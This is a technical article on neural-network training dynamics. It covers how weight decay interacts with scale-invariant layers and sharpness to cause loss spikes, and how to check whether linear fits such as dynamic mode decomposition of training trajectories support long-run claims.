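In *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022), the same group (Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues) rescaled the weights to a constant norm after every step, which keeps the effective learning rate fixed. At low rates training converged. At medium rates the loss fluctuated around a level well above zero, a regime they call chaotic equilibrium. At high rates the network did no better than guessing.

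Their toy function adds several copies of the function above, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on. Copy i has sharpness 2αᵢ at norm 1, so it converges only if its squared norm exceeds ηαᵢ. If all copies share a total squared norm of 1, convergence requires η < 1/Σαᵢ. For weights of 1, 2 and 4 the threshold is 1/7, although the most curved copy would converge for η below 1/4 if it had the whole squared norm.

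With ordinary weight decay restored, learning rates at the upper end of the convergence regime produced the periodic jumps, while higher learning rates led to the steady state that other researchers had reported. The two findings had seemed to conflict because they came from different learning rates.

*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* gives the theory for full-batch gradient descent with small ηλ. Near a minimum the gradient is small, so decay shrinks the weights until they reach the critical norm. The direction then oscillates around a connected set of minima and drifts slowly towards flatter ones, so ρ, which the paper calls the spherical sharpness, falls. The ordinary sharpness meanwhile stays near 2/η, so the norm falls too, staying near √(ηρ/2). By the drift formula, ρ falls by at most a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 in 1/(ηλ) steps, the same factor by which decay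 alone would shrink the squared norm.

Instability can improve test accuracy, at least on small tasks. In one experiment, an image network trained with weight decay fitted all its CIFAR-10 training data after about 680 steps, when its test accuracy was 69.1%. Test accuracy rose to 72.0% by step 47,000, and then to 84.3% after training became unstable. Without weight decay, test accuracy stopped at 66.4%.

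### Whether the balance point is stable

These results suggest that the balance between growth and decay is intrinsically unstable at a constant learning rate. Whether that is right depends on where the gradients come from.

Let G again be the gradient length at norm 1. The equilibrium norm found earlier lies above the critical norm only if

G > ρ√(ηλ/2)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, G must exceed 0.005ρ. Under full-batch gradient descent, training can make progress while the norm is above the critical value, and this progress reduces G. Eventually G no longer exceeds 0.005ρ, and the norm falls to the critical value. The oscillation supplies enough gradient to hold the norm up only at that value.

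For x²/(x²+y²) with η = 1 and λ = 0.01, one can find this balance exactly. The norm is 1 and the direction swings about 4 degrees to either side of the minimum. After allowing for the alternating sign, linearising the update at this point gives a pair of eigenvalues of magnitude exactly 1, so a small deviation neither grows nor fades but circles the balance point about every 22 steps. The run in the table circles the same point at a greater distance. "Intrinsically unstable" is therefore too strong for this function, though the balance point does not attract nearby trajectories either. In other losses, higher-order terms determine whether the circles widen or narrow.

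Noise from small batches keeps G from vanishing. The fourth power of the norm then has the eigenvalue 1 − 4ηλ, so deviations shrink. Language-model pretraining, where the loss stays well above zero, meets this condition. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the scale of the weights settles where updates and decay nearly cancel, close to √(η/λ), although the coefficient differs between models.

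Small batches alone do not prevent collapses. Once a network fits every example confidently, each example's gradient becomes small, and so does the gradient noise. Lobacheva and colleagues saw collapses under SGD for this reason. They suspect that earlier reports of equilibrium came from runs still in the first phase, since data augmentation makes the training set harder to fit and short runs end too soon.

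| Setting | What happens to the gradient | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch, constant η | Shrinks until the norm reaches the critical value | Oscillation or repeated jumps |
| Small batches, every example fitted, constant η | Noise fades with the loss | Repeated jumps in long runs |
| Small batches, loss well above zero, constant η | Noise remains | Steady norm, if it is above the critical value |
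| Falling η | Depends on the data | Equilibrium moves further above the critical norm |

The last row follows from the two formulas. If η falls tenfold and λ, G and ρ stay the same, the critical norm falls by a factor of 3.2 but the equilibrium norm by only 1.8. If λ falls in proportion to η, the equilibrium norm does not change. Raising η increases the critical norm more than the equilibrium norm, so a late increase can trigger a spike in weights that had been stable.

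Training can also reach the stability limit without weight decay. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) studies SGD that divides each step by the gradient's length. The effective learning rate rises as the gradient shrinks, until it reaches 2 divided by the sharpness. The behaviour after that depends on the batch size. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't prove that weight decay was the cause.

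### Networks without normalisation

If the weights are not scale-invariant, decay can lower the sharpness instead of raising it. In an L-layer ReLU network without biases, trained with squared error, the part of the Hessian that remains once the data are fitted is proportional to the weight norm to the power 2(L − 1). Halving all the weights of a three-layer network divides this part by 16, whereas halving scale-invariant weights multiplies their sharpness by 4. This probably explains why the MNIST networks without normalisation had no spikes.

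Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers, biases and no normalisation on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02. The sharpness of the unpenalised loss settled near 80 consistently across six seeds. Because the penalty adds λ to every curvature, one would expect the sharpness to settle at 2/η − λ = 99.98.

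Training became unstable even though the sharpness was 20% below the limit of 2/η. Until about step 7,000, every step lowered the loss. After that, individual steps frequently raised it, although the loss kept falling on average. A sharpness below 2/η therefore does not prove that training is stable.

Their explanation adds decay to the two-variable loss from the start of this section. With x and y as before, the updates become

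x ← −(1 + ηy + ηλ)x − ηλcₓ
y ← (1 − ηλ)y + η(α − βx²/2) − ηλc

Here β is the squared norm of the gradient of the sharpness, and cₓ slightly shifts the centre of the oscillation. The important quantity is c, the rate at which the sharpness rises as all the weights scale up. Weight decay has two effects in this model.

When c is small, the sharpness oscillates around 2/η − λ, and weight decay damps the oscillation like friction on a spring, so its amplitude shrinks as exp(−ηλt/2). Saether and colleagues saw smaller oscillations in a convolutional network, whose sharpness did reach the usual limit. But with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.02, an oscillation should shrink by only about a tenth in 1,000 steps by this formula, so the strong damping they report soon after the network reached the limit may have a further cause.

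When c exceeds α/λ + λ, decay lowers the sharpness faster than training raises it. The sharpness then settles at 2/η + α/λ − c without oscillation holding it down. In the reported measurements, the fully connected network crossed this threshold before its sharpness reached 2/η, but the convolutional network did not.

For fully scale-invariant weights, the scaling rule gives c = −2 times the sharpness. The decay term is then positive, so the same model predicts that decay raises the sharpness towards the limit.

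The model explains the low sharpness but not the continued jumps in the loss. At a sharpness of 80, each step should multiply a deviation by about −0.6, so an oscillation should die out within a few steps. Oscillations may persist because ReLU units switch on and off abruptly, which changes the gradient in ways the Hessian does not capture. The experiments also cover only small networks trained on full batches with squared error.

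### Why confidence lowers the sharpness

Under cross-entropy, sharpness can fall late in training even without weight decay, because the loss curvature shrinks as the margin grows. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the wrong class. This is 0.25 when the two classes are equally likely and about exp(−m) at a large margin m. In the one-weight example, the curvature falls to 0.001 by step 1,000 and then continues to fall like 1/(ηt). Squared error does not have this effect, because its curvature in the network's output is constant.

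In a deeper network two effects compete. Suppose three layers share one weight w, so that the margin is w³. A larger w makes the margin more sensitive to further changes, which raises the curvature, while growing confidence lowers it. The second derivative of log(1 + exp(−w³)) is:

| w | Margin | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.53 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.16 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.04 |

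Sensitivity grows like a power of the weight, but p shrinks exponentially, so the sharpness eventually falls. A network can therefore reach the edge of stability, stay there for a while and leave it as its logits grow.

The lower sharpness does not show whether the predictions have improved, because multiplying the logits by a constant can cause it. If decay limits the logits, sharpness stops falling. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.001, the curvature settles at about 0.005.

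Weight decay still acts on scale-invariant layers as the network grows more confident, but the gradients that keep the layers' weight norms up shrink. This is why the collapses in the image networks followed near-perfect training accuracy.

### Signs to watch for and what to change

The most useful early sign is a scale-invariant layer whose norm keeps falling after the loss has become low. Another is a growing angle between successive weight vectors. Lobacheva and colleagues saw the cosine distance between successive weights start to grow halfway through the shrinking phase, well before the loss jumped. Neither measurement requires the Hessian. One can find the responsible layer by estimating each layer's sharpness, repeatedly multiplying a vector by that layer's block of the Hessian, and comparing the layer's norm with √(ηρ/2). Under Adam, this comparison is only a rough guide.

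The order of events helps to distinguish loss jumps caused by weight decay from those caused by rounding error. When floating-point error causes a jump under Adam without decay, the weight norm grows rapidly before the loss jumps. When decay is the cause, the norm falls first and grows only after the loss has started to rise.

| What the run shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Norm falls for a long time, then loss and norm jump | Decay took the weights below the critical norm | Lower λ or η, or fix the norm |
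| Norm grows quickly, then the loss jumps | Rounding in the loss | Recompute the loss in higher precision |
| Loss alternates up and down but falls overall | Edge of stability | Lower η if the trajectory must be smooth |
| Sharpness falls while the logits grow | Growing confidence | Compare with the sharpness after rescaling the logits |

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the jump can confirm the diagnosis. The restarted run uses the same batches but keeps the norms of the scale-invariant layers fixed. If the jump disappears, the shrinking norm caused it. A run restarted just before the jump may still spike once more, as happened in the run whose norms were fixed at epoch 180.

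Lowering λ makes collapses rarer and raises the equilibrium norm, but if the gradients vanish completely, it only postpones collapse. Lowering η helps at once, because the critical norm falls with √η while the weight norm stays the same. Removing decay from scale-invariant layers stops the shrinkage, but their effective learning rate then keeps falling, which can slow learning in a long run. Fixing the norm by projection prevents both the shrinkage and the falling learning rate, provided the chosen norm is above the critical value for the sharpest direction encountered in training.

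The output layer should normally keep its decay. It did not cause the spikes in the ablation, and removing its decay would let the logits grow without limit on separable data.

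## Choosing what to track and checking a linear fit

An analyst can fit a linear rule to the weights themselves, the norm of a layer's weights, the model's outputs or the steps between checkpoints. Each choice hides some forms of rescaling and exposes others. A bounded quantity is easier to fit than a growing one, but it can converge even when the weights do not.

### Norm and direction

The simplest change is to split each group of weights w into its norm ‖w‖ and its direction w/‖w‖, so that all the growth is in the norm. For scale-invariant weights, the norm's fourth power under SGD, or its square under Adam, roughly follows a linear rule with an offset, so it suits a linear fit. For output weights, one should first subtract the class average, which only shifts all the logits by the same amount.

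The weight direction has length 1 and cannot grow, but it may converge so slowly that a linear fit gives the wrong limit. When a linear classifier's weights are displaced sideways by 1 from the maximum-margin direction, the angle between the two is still 8 degrees at step 1,000 (for γ = 1). A linear fit with an offset gives a limit near 7 degrees, but the angle actually goes to zero.

### Logits and probabilities on a fixed probe set

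Outputs on a fixed set of examples, called a probe set, don't depend on how the layers share scale. Subtracting each example's average logit also removes a shift that doesn't affect the softmax. The centred logits can still grow without limit on separable data. Dividing each example's centred logits by their length removes this growth, but also removes information about the model's confidence.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compares networks with unrelated weights by their predicted probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. With N examples and C classes, each network is a point with N(C − 1) coordinates that moves during training. Different architectures took distinguishable paths, while the optimiser and regularisation changed the path little. Probabilities are therefore a poor choice for studying weight decay, since two runs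 can have similar probabilities and very different weight norms.

The logarithm of the correct answer's probability is the loss with its sign reversed. On a fitted example it rises towards zero even if the weights never settle. In the one-weight example with η = 1, the loss is about 1/t, and at step 1,000 the two kinds of linear fit make different errors:

- With an offset, the fit predicts that the loss will stop at half its current value.
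- Without an offset, it predicts exponential decay. After 10,000 more steps its forecast is about 2,000 times too small.

When the model gets an example wrong, the log-probability of the correct class falls without limit as the logits grow. Rounding can also make a 32-bit loss reach exactly zero and stay there.

### Updates instead of positions

Tracking the updates, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, removes the starting point. Under logarithmic growth the updates shrink like 1/t, so they converge to zero, but their sum diverges and the weights grow without bound. Fitting the updates doesn't avoid the earlier errors. If positions follow xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + b, the updates follow the same rule without b, so a fit to the updates describes the same motion as a fit to positions with an offset. In the one-weight example, it again predicts a limit about 1 above the current weight.

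Updates are more useful for finding which weights move together. *Mode Dynamics* takes the main directions of a run's updates and computes how much each one changes the outputs. In a small regression network, the ten leading directions reproduced the accumulated change in the outputs almost exactly at epoch 20,000 (R² = 0.998), but only when each direction's effect was recomputed along the training path. When the effects were computed once, at the starting weights, the reconstruction got worse as training went on.

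The directions depend on the units of the weights and on the spacing of the checkpoints. The one-step R² also became unstable near convergence, because the outputs hardly changed and even tiny errors were large relative to those changes. Any relative error has this problem when the tracked quantity has almost stopped changing.

| Quantity | Rescaling it removes | What it loses | Can it grow without limit? |
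|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | None | Nothing | Yes |
| Norm of a group | None, since it measures the scale | Direction | Yes |
| Direction of a group | Scaling of that group | Confidence or step size | No |
| Centred logits | Common shifts, scale traded between layers | Which layer changed | Yes |
| Centred logits divided by their length | The same, plus the scale of the logits | Confidence | No |
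| Probabilities | Common shifts, scale traded between layers | Differences between very confident predictions | No |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | Common shifts, scale traded between layers | How probability divides among wrong answers | Only downward |
| Updates | None, but they remove the starting point | Position | Usually not, though their sum can |

### What noise does to the eigenvalues

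Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) has trouble with noise in any field. According to *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023), it often fails to reproduce even the series it was fitted to when the data are noisy. In *Challenges in Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021), Wu, Brunton and Revzen tested it on a known, stable linear system with three variables. They added a little noise and observed the variables through slightly nonlinear functions. The trajectories looked the same to a casual observer with or without the nonlinearity, but DMD often missed the true eigenvalues and forecast poorly.

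Noise can make a growing quantity appear to settle at a fixed value. Suppose a recorded logit rises by 0.001 per step for 100 steps, and dropout adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over the window, the steady rise has a variance of 0.00083 and the noise has a variance of 0.0001. When each value is fitted against the previous one, noise in the previous value lowers the slope from 1 to 0.83/0.93, or about 0.89. This slope implies that the logit settles with a relaxation time of about nine steps, at a value it has already passed. With a window of 1,000 steps, the implied relaxation time is about 830 steps. A relaxation time that grows with the window is therefore a warning sign that the fixed value may not be real.

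One remedy in the comparison by Wu and colleagues is forward-backward DMD, which also fits the data in reverse order. In the logit example, both fits give a slope of 0.89. Dividing the forward slope by the backward one and taking the square root gives 1, the correct value. This removes the bias, but the result still describes steady growth only within the window.

Analysts often discard eigenvalues whose modes have little energy (summed squares). *Data driven modal decompositions* (2017) warns that this can discard real dynamics, because a mode's energy depends on the units of the data. A growing output layer can similarly dominate the energy and hide smaller motions that matter more for the predictions.

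### DMD on the distribution of log-probabilities

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, apply DMD to outputs instead of weights. They trained two-layer transformers with AdamW on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs and up to 6,000 steps. The analysis works as follows:

1. Every two steps, record the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples.
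2. Summarise the 100 numbers by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. This ignores which example has which value, and it does not depend on the order of the hidden units.
3. Stack the quantiles from several successive recordings and fit a linear rule within each window of training, normally 500 steps.
4. Rebuild the window from its first state and the leading modes. The residual is the size of the error divided by the size of the data.

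They first checked that the fit does better than a forecast of "no change". The errors are relative errors for one-step forecasts on held-out steps inside the window.

| Decay coefficient | DMD error | "No change" error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.308 | 0.654 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.378 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.457 | 45% |

The fit helped at every setting, and most without decay. When a model has fitted its training set exactly, its weights have no finite resting point unless decay is applied, so a good one-step forecast is no evidence that such a point exists. The errors are also large for a single step. Wang and colleagues present the comparison as a check that the fit captures more than noise, and do not recommend the method for general forecasting.

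Their main result concerns the residual, which tends to rise around grokking. On 17 runs with new random seeds, 5 of which grokked, the residual separated the grokking runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.93 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen other run, and guessing gives 0.5.

The residual worked less well as an alarm. The alarm fired when the residual exceeded ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. It caught 4 of the 5 grokking runs, a median of 1,068 steps before test accuracy rose, but also fired in 6 of the 12 others. In a second group of 16 runs, with seeds used earlier in the project, it never fired, although 5 of them grokked. A threshold of five times the baseline caught every grokking run in the first group but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12 others.

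Weight decay complicates the comparison because the grokking runs had coefficients of 1 or more, so any signal that detects strong decay will score well. On a related pool of 22 runs, the total weight norm reached an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.41 for the residual's maximum over the run. The residual did better at locating fragile periods within a run. Small random changes to the weights disturbed accuracy about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. When Wang and colleagues sorted the same runs by weight norm instead, the order reversed. Halving the learning rate when the alarm fired did not reliably speed up grokking, and it prevented grokking in one run out of ten.

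The alarms depended on the quantity tracked. Tracking log-probabilities produced an alarm in all four grokking runs, twice before test accuracy rose. Tracking logits produced three alarms, all too late, and tracking hidden activations produced none. Activations may still carry a signal, because the method reduces each tracked quantity to quantiles of single numbers, which suits log-probabilities better than long activation vectors.

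### Reading eigenvalues only where the residual is small

Wang and colleagues interpret the eigenvalues only in windows with a low residual. The eigenvalues come from the fitted rule, so they describe the training in a window only if that rule can reproduce it. A high residual is only a sign that something is changing.

A low residual is necessary but not enough to trust a linear fit. In the one-weight example, the fit without an offset reproduces steps 1,000 to 1,100 to within about 0.1%, but its long-run forecast is far too large. Even predicting no change gives an error of only 0.8% in that window, because the weight is near 7 and moves by 0.1. It is therefore better to divide the fit's error by the size of the movement than by the size of the data.

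Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, and also test each eigenvalue separately. Their DMD follows signals from one transformer layer to the next, not from one training step to the next, but the same tests apply to training steps. For each eigenvalue μ, the fit predicts that a particular combination of the tracked quantities is multiplied by μ at every step. The eigenvalue's residual is the error in that prediction divided by the size of the combination, and they discard eigenvalues whose residual exceeds 0.1.

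That threshold is too loose for slow training dynamics unless the analyst subtracts the mean first, as Kim and colleagues do. A quantity that stays near 7 and barely moves gives a residual of about |1 − μ| for any proposed eigenvalue μ. A value of μ = 0.95 would therefore pass, although it implies a relaxation time of only 20 steps. Requiring the residual to be much smaller than |1 − μ| is safer. Even then, the test covers only the recorded steps, and the one-weight fit with an offset would pass it.

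### Spectra of update windows

Several studies examine the shape of recent updates instead of using the fitted rule. The last W updates form the rows of a matrix, whose singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how much movement lies along each main direction. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) compared 24 small transformers trained with a decay coefficient of 1 with 24 trained without decay. All 24 models trained with decay grokked, as did one trained without it. The tasks were modular arithmetic, tracking the depth of nested brackets, and SCAN, which asks a model to translate commands into actions.

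The gap σ₂² − σ₃² fell about 33-fold on brackets, 43-fold on SCAN and 40-fold on arithmetic before the models grokked. The gap depends on the size of the updates as well as their shape, so it would fall 40-fold if every update became 6.3 times smaller with no change in direction. The gap also declined in the brackets and SCAN controls, though gradually, so a decline alone is not enough to predict grokking. For brackets, the checkpoints were so sparse that each window held only three updates.

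A ratio of singular values doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. In the arithmetic runs, one such ratio was 1.40 early in training with weight decay and 2.58 without it. This difference appeared long before grokking, so the ratio can reflect the decay setting whether or not the model is about to grok.

Weight decay can supply most of the movement along the leading direction. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, split each AdamW update into its gradient part and its decay part, −ηλθ. Before grokking, the gradient part supplied 98% of the movement along the leading direction on brackets and 89% on SCAN. At grokking, these shares fell to 5% and 0.2%. Later in the brackets runs, the gradient's share returned to 87%.

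Removing the two leading directions from the attention weights cut accuracy on brackets by 0.58, while removing two random directions had no effect. Xu concludes that the model's function depends on the leading directions. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the decay part of an update points along the weights, so a direction that decay dominates can contain much of the weight vector. Two random directions among 131,072 contain about 0.0015% of its squared length. A fair control would remove as much of the weight vector as removing the leading directions does.

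At larger scale, *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) tracked language models with 51 and 124 million parameters. In the smaller model, the ratio at the main gap rose, stayed high, then collapsed at about step 7,500 in all four seeds. The ratio changed before the validation loss at some window lengths but not at others.

| Updates per window | 51 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
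|---|---|---|
| 10 | Loss leads by one checkpoint | Loss leads by one checkpoint |
| 20 | Ratio leads by one | Simultaneous |
| 30 | Not tested | Ratio leads by two |

Xu attributes the reversal to longer windows averaging over more of the run. Labeling each window by its first update, as Xu does, may also contribute. If the comparison uses the same labels, longer windows include more later updates, which would make the ratio seem to lead. Xu also cautions that about 50 checkpoints give little statistical power, and finds that the ratio has no practical advantage over measuring validation loss directly in the larger model.

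Storing 100 random projections of each update, instead of all 124 million numbers, reproduced the ratio with an average error of 5.7%. But the ratio in that model peaked at only about 1.13, so an error of this size is roughly half the amount by which the peak exceeds 1.

### Eigenvalues that miss temporary growth

Even correct eigenvalues can give an incomplete picture of a short run. The matrix

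A = [0.9 10; 0 0.8]

has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, so every deviation eventually fades. Starting from (0, 1), the first component nevertheless rises to 10, 17 and 21.7, peaks at 26.9 after six steps and is still 0.5 after fifty. The two eigenvectors are almost parallel, so a small deviation can be the difference of two large ones that fade at different rates. A matrix whose eigenvectors are perpendicular is called normal, and it cannot do this. The condition number κ measures the departure. It is 1 for perpendicular eigenvectors and about 200 here, and it limits how far a deviation can grow before it fades.

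The linearised step of plain gradient descent has a symmetric matrix, with or without an L2 penalty, so its eigenvalues are enough to describe the local behaviour. Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, shows that momentum and Adam generally break this symmetry. Ghosh trained a 241-parameter regression network using momentum and a learning rate about 1.7 times the stability limit, and computed the exact matrix of the linearised step every five steps. The loss spiked nine times between steps 15 and 95. The spectral radius, the largest |μ|, stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout and did not distinguish the spiking phase from the calm one. κ was mostly between 50 and 500 during the spikes and between 10 and 30 afterwards.

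κ was better at measuring how severe the instability was than at predicting it. It gave no warning of the first two spikes and 10 to 45 steps of warning before later ones. The sharpness crossed its threshold at about step 10, before any of the spikes. With a gentler start, across five seeds, there were no sharp spikes and κ stayed between 30 and 100, so the phases could not be compared. Under Adam, the computed spectral radius rose to 33 even though the loss converged normally, because Ghosh's approximation treats Adam's scaling as fixed when it is actually changing.

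κ also depends on units. In Ghosh's one-parameter example, a deviation can grow 5.1-fold in the first step. If one measures the momentum in units that make the two off-diagonal entries equal in size, the figure falls to 1.4, with the same eigenvalues and the same training run.

For a DMD fit, the larger concern is that nearly parallel eigenvectors make the eigenvalues very sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Changing the 0 in the matrix above to 0.002 moves the eigenvalue 0.9 to exactly 1.0. Wang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both warn about this sensitivity. Before interpreting an eigenvalue near the unit circle, one should compute κ for the fitted matrix and refit with some snapshots left out.

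### A checking procedure

The following checks assume that the analyst has already found which weights can be rescaled and has ruled out rounding error.

1. **Test for a trend in the norm.** For each group that rescales the logits, record the norm at steps t, 2t, 4t and 8t. In the one-weight example with η = 1 and t = 100, the weight rises by 0.7 at each doubling without decay. With λ = 0.001 it rises by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Equal increases suggest logarithmic growth, and rapidly shrinking ones suggest a resting point. Increases that themselves double are typical of Adam's early phase. If the learning rate changes, use the summed learning rates instead of the step count.

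2. **Compare the window with the relaxation time.** Directions that the data leave free need about 1/(ηλ) steps. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, that is 1,000 steps at λ = 1, twice the length of a window. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model it is 2,000 steps, about one window. When Xu fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter model, it was about 330,000 steps, and the recording covered fewer than 8,000. No analysis of that recording can show where decay would take the weights. A window of three relaxation times is a reasonable minimum.

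3. **Refit on shifted windows.** Near a stable fixed point, the eigenvalues and the predicted limit stay the same. Under logarithmic growth, 1 − μ halves each time the step count doubles, and the predicted limit moves up with the weight. Vary the window's length as well as its position, to expose the effect of noise.

4. **Forecast held-out steps.** Hold out the end of the recording, not steps scattered through it, since filling in missing steps is much easier than extrapolating. Compare the forecast with "no change" and with a straight line in the logarithm of the step count. The second comparison is necessary. At step 1,000 of the one-weight example, the fit with an offset beats "no change" as a forecast for step 101,000 and is still wrong by 3.6. The logarithmic line is almost exact.

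5. **Repeat with another λ.** Continue from the same checkpoint with at least two decay settings. If decay creates the resting point, lowering λ should raise the resting weight and lengthen the relaxation time, as in the one-weight example.

Xu's brackets experiment shows what the last check can reveal. Continuing after grokking with different coefficients gave these results:

| Decay coefficient | Test accuracy | Weight norm |
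|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed while the norm varied almost threefold, so tracking accuracy would have shown little difference between the runs. Under AdamW, the formula for the balance between noise and decay predicts that doubling λ divides the norm by 1.41, but the measured factors are 1.16 and 1.07. Either the norms had not yet settled or the data kept them from shrinking further, and in both cases the formula would predict the norm poorly.

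### Which outcomes permit a long-run claim

| Outcome of the checks | What one can claim |
|---|---|
| The norm levels off over several relaxation times, eigenvalues inside the unit circle agree across windows, held-out forecasts beat both baselines, and changing λ moves the resting point as expected | The weights approach a fixed point, at an estimated rate |
| The norm levels off but the direction keeps turning | The norm has an equilibrium, but the long-run weights remain unknown |
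| The norm rises equally with each doubling of the step count | No fixed point in the range observed. Logarithmic extrapolation is reasonable if the data are separable and the features have stopped changing |
| Forecasts beat "no change" only over short horizons, or eigenvalues drift towards 1 | A description of the recorded window and a short forecast |
| The residual is large | The linear rule does not fit, so the eigenvalues support no claim |
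| Outputs settle but the weight norm does not | The predictions on the probe set are settling, and nothing follows for the weights |

The first row supports claims only about runs with the same data, optimiser, λ and learning rate. If the learning rate falls to zero, every quantity in the table can level off simply because the steps have become tiny. To check whether the weights have reached a real resting point, one can restart training from the final checkpoint at a constant learning rate and see whether they move away.
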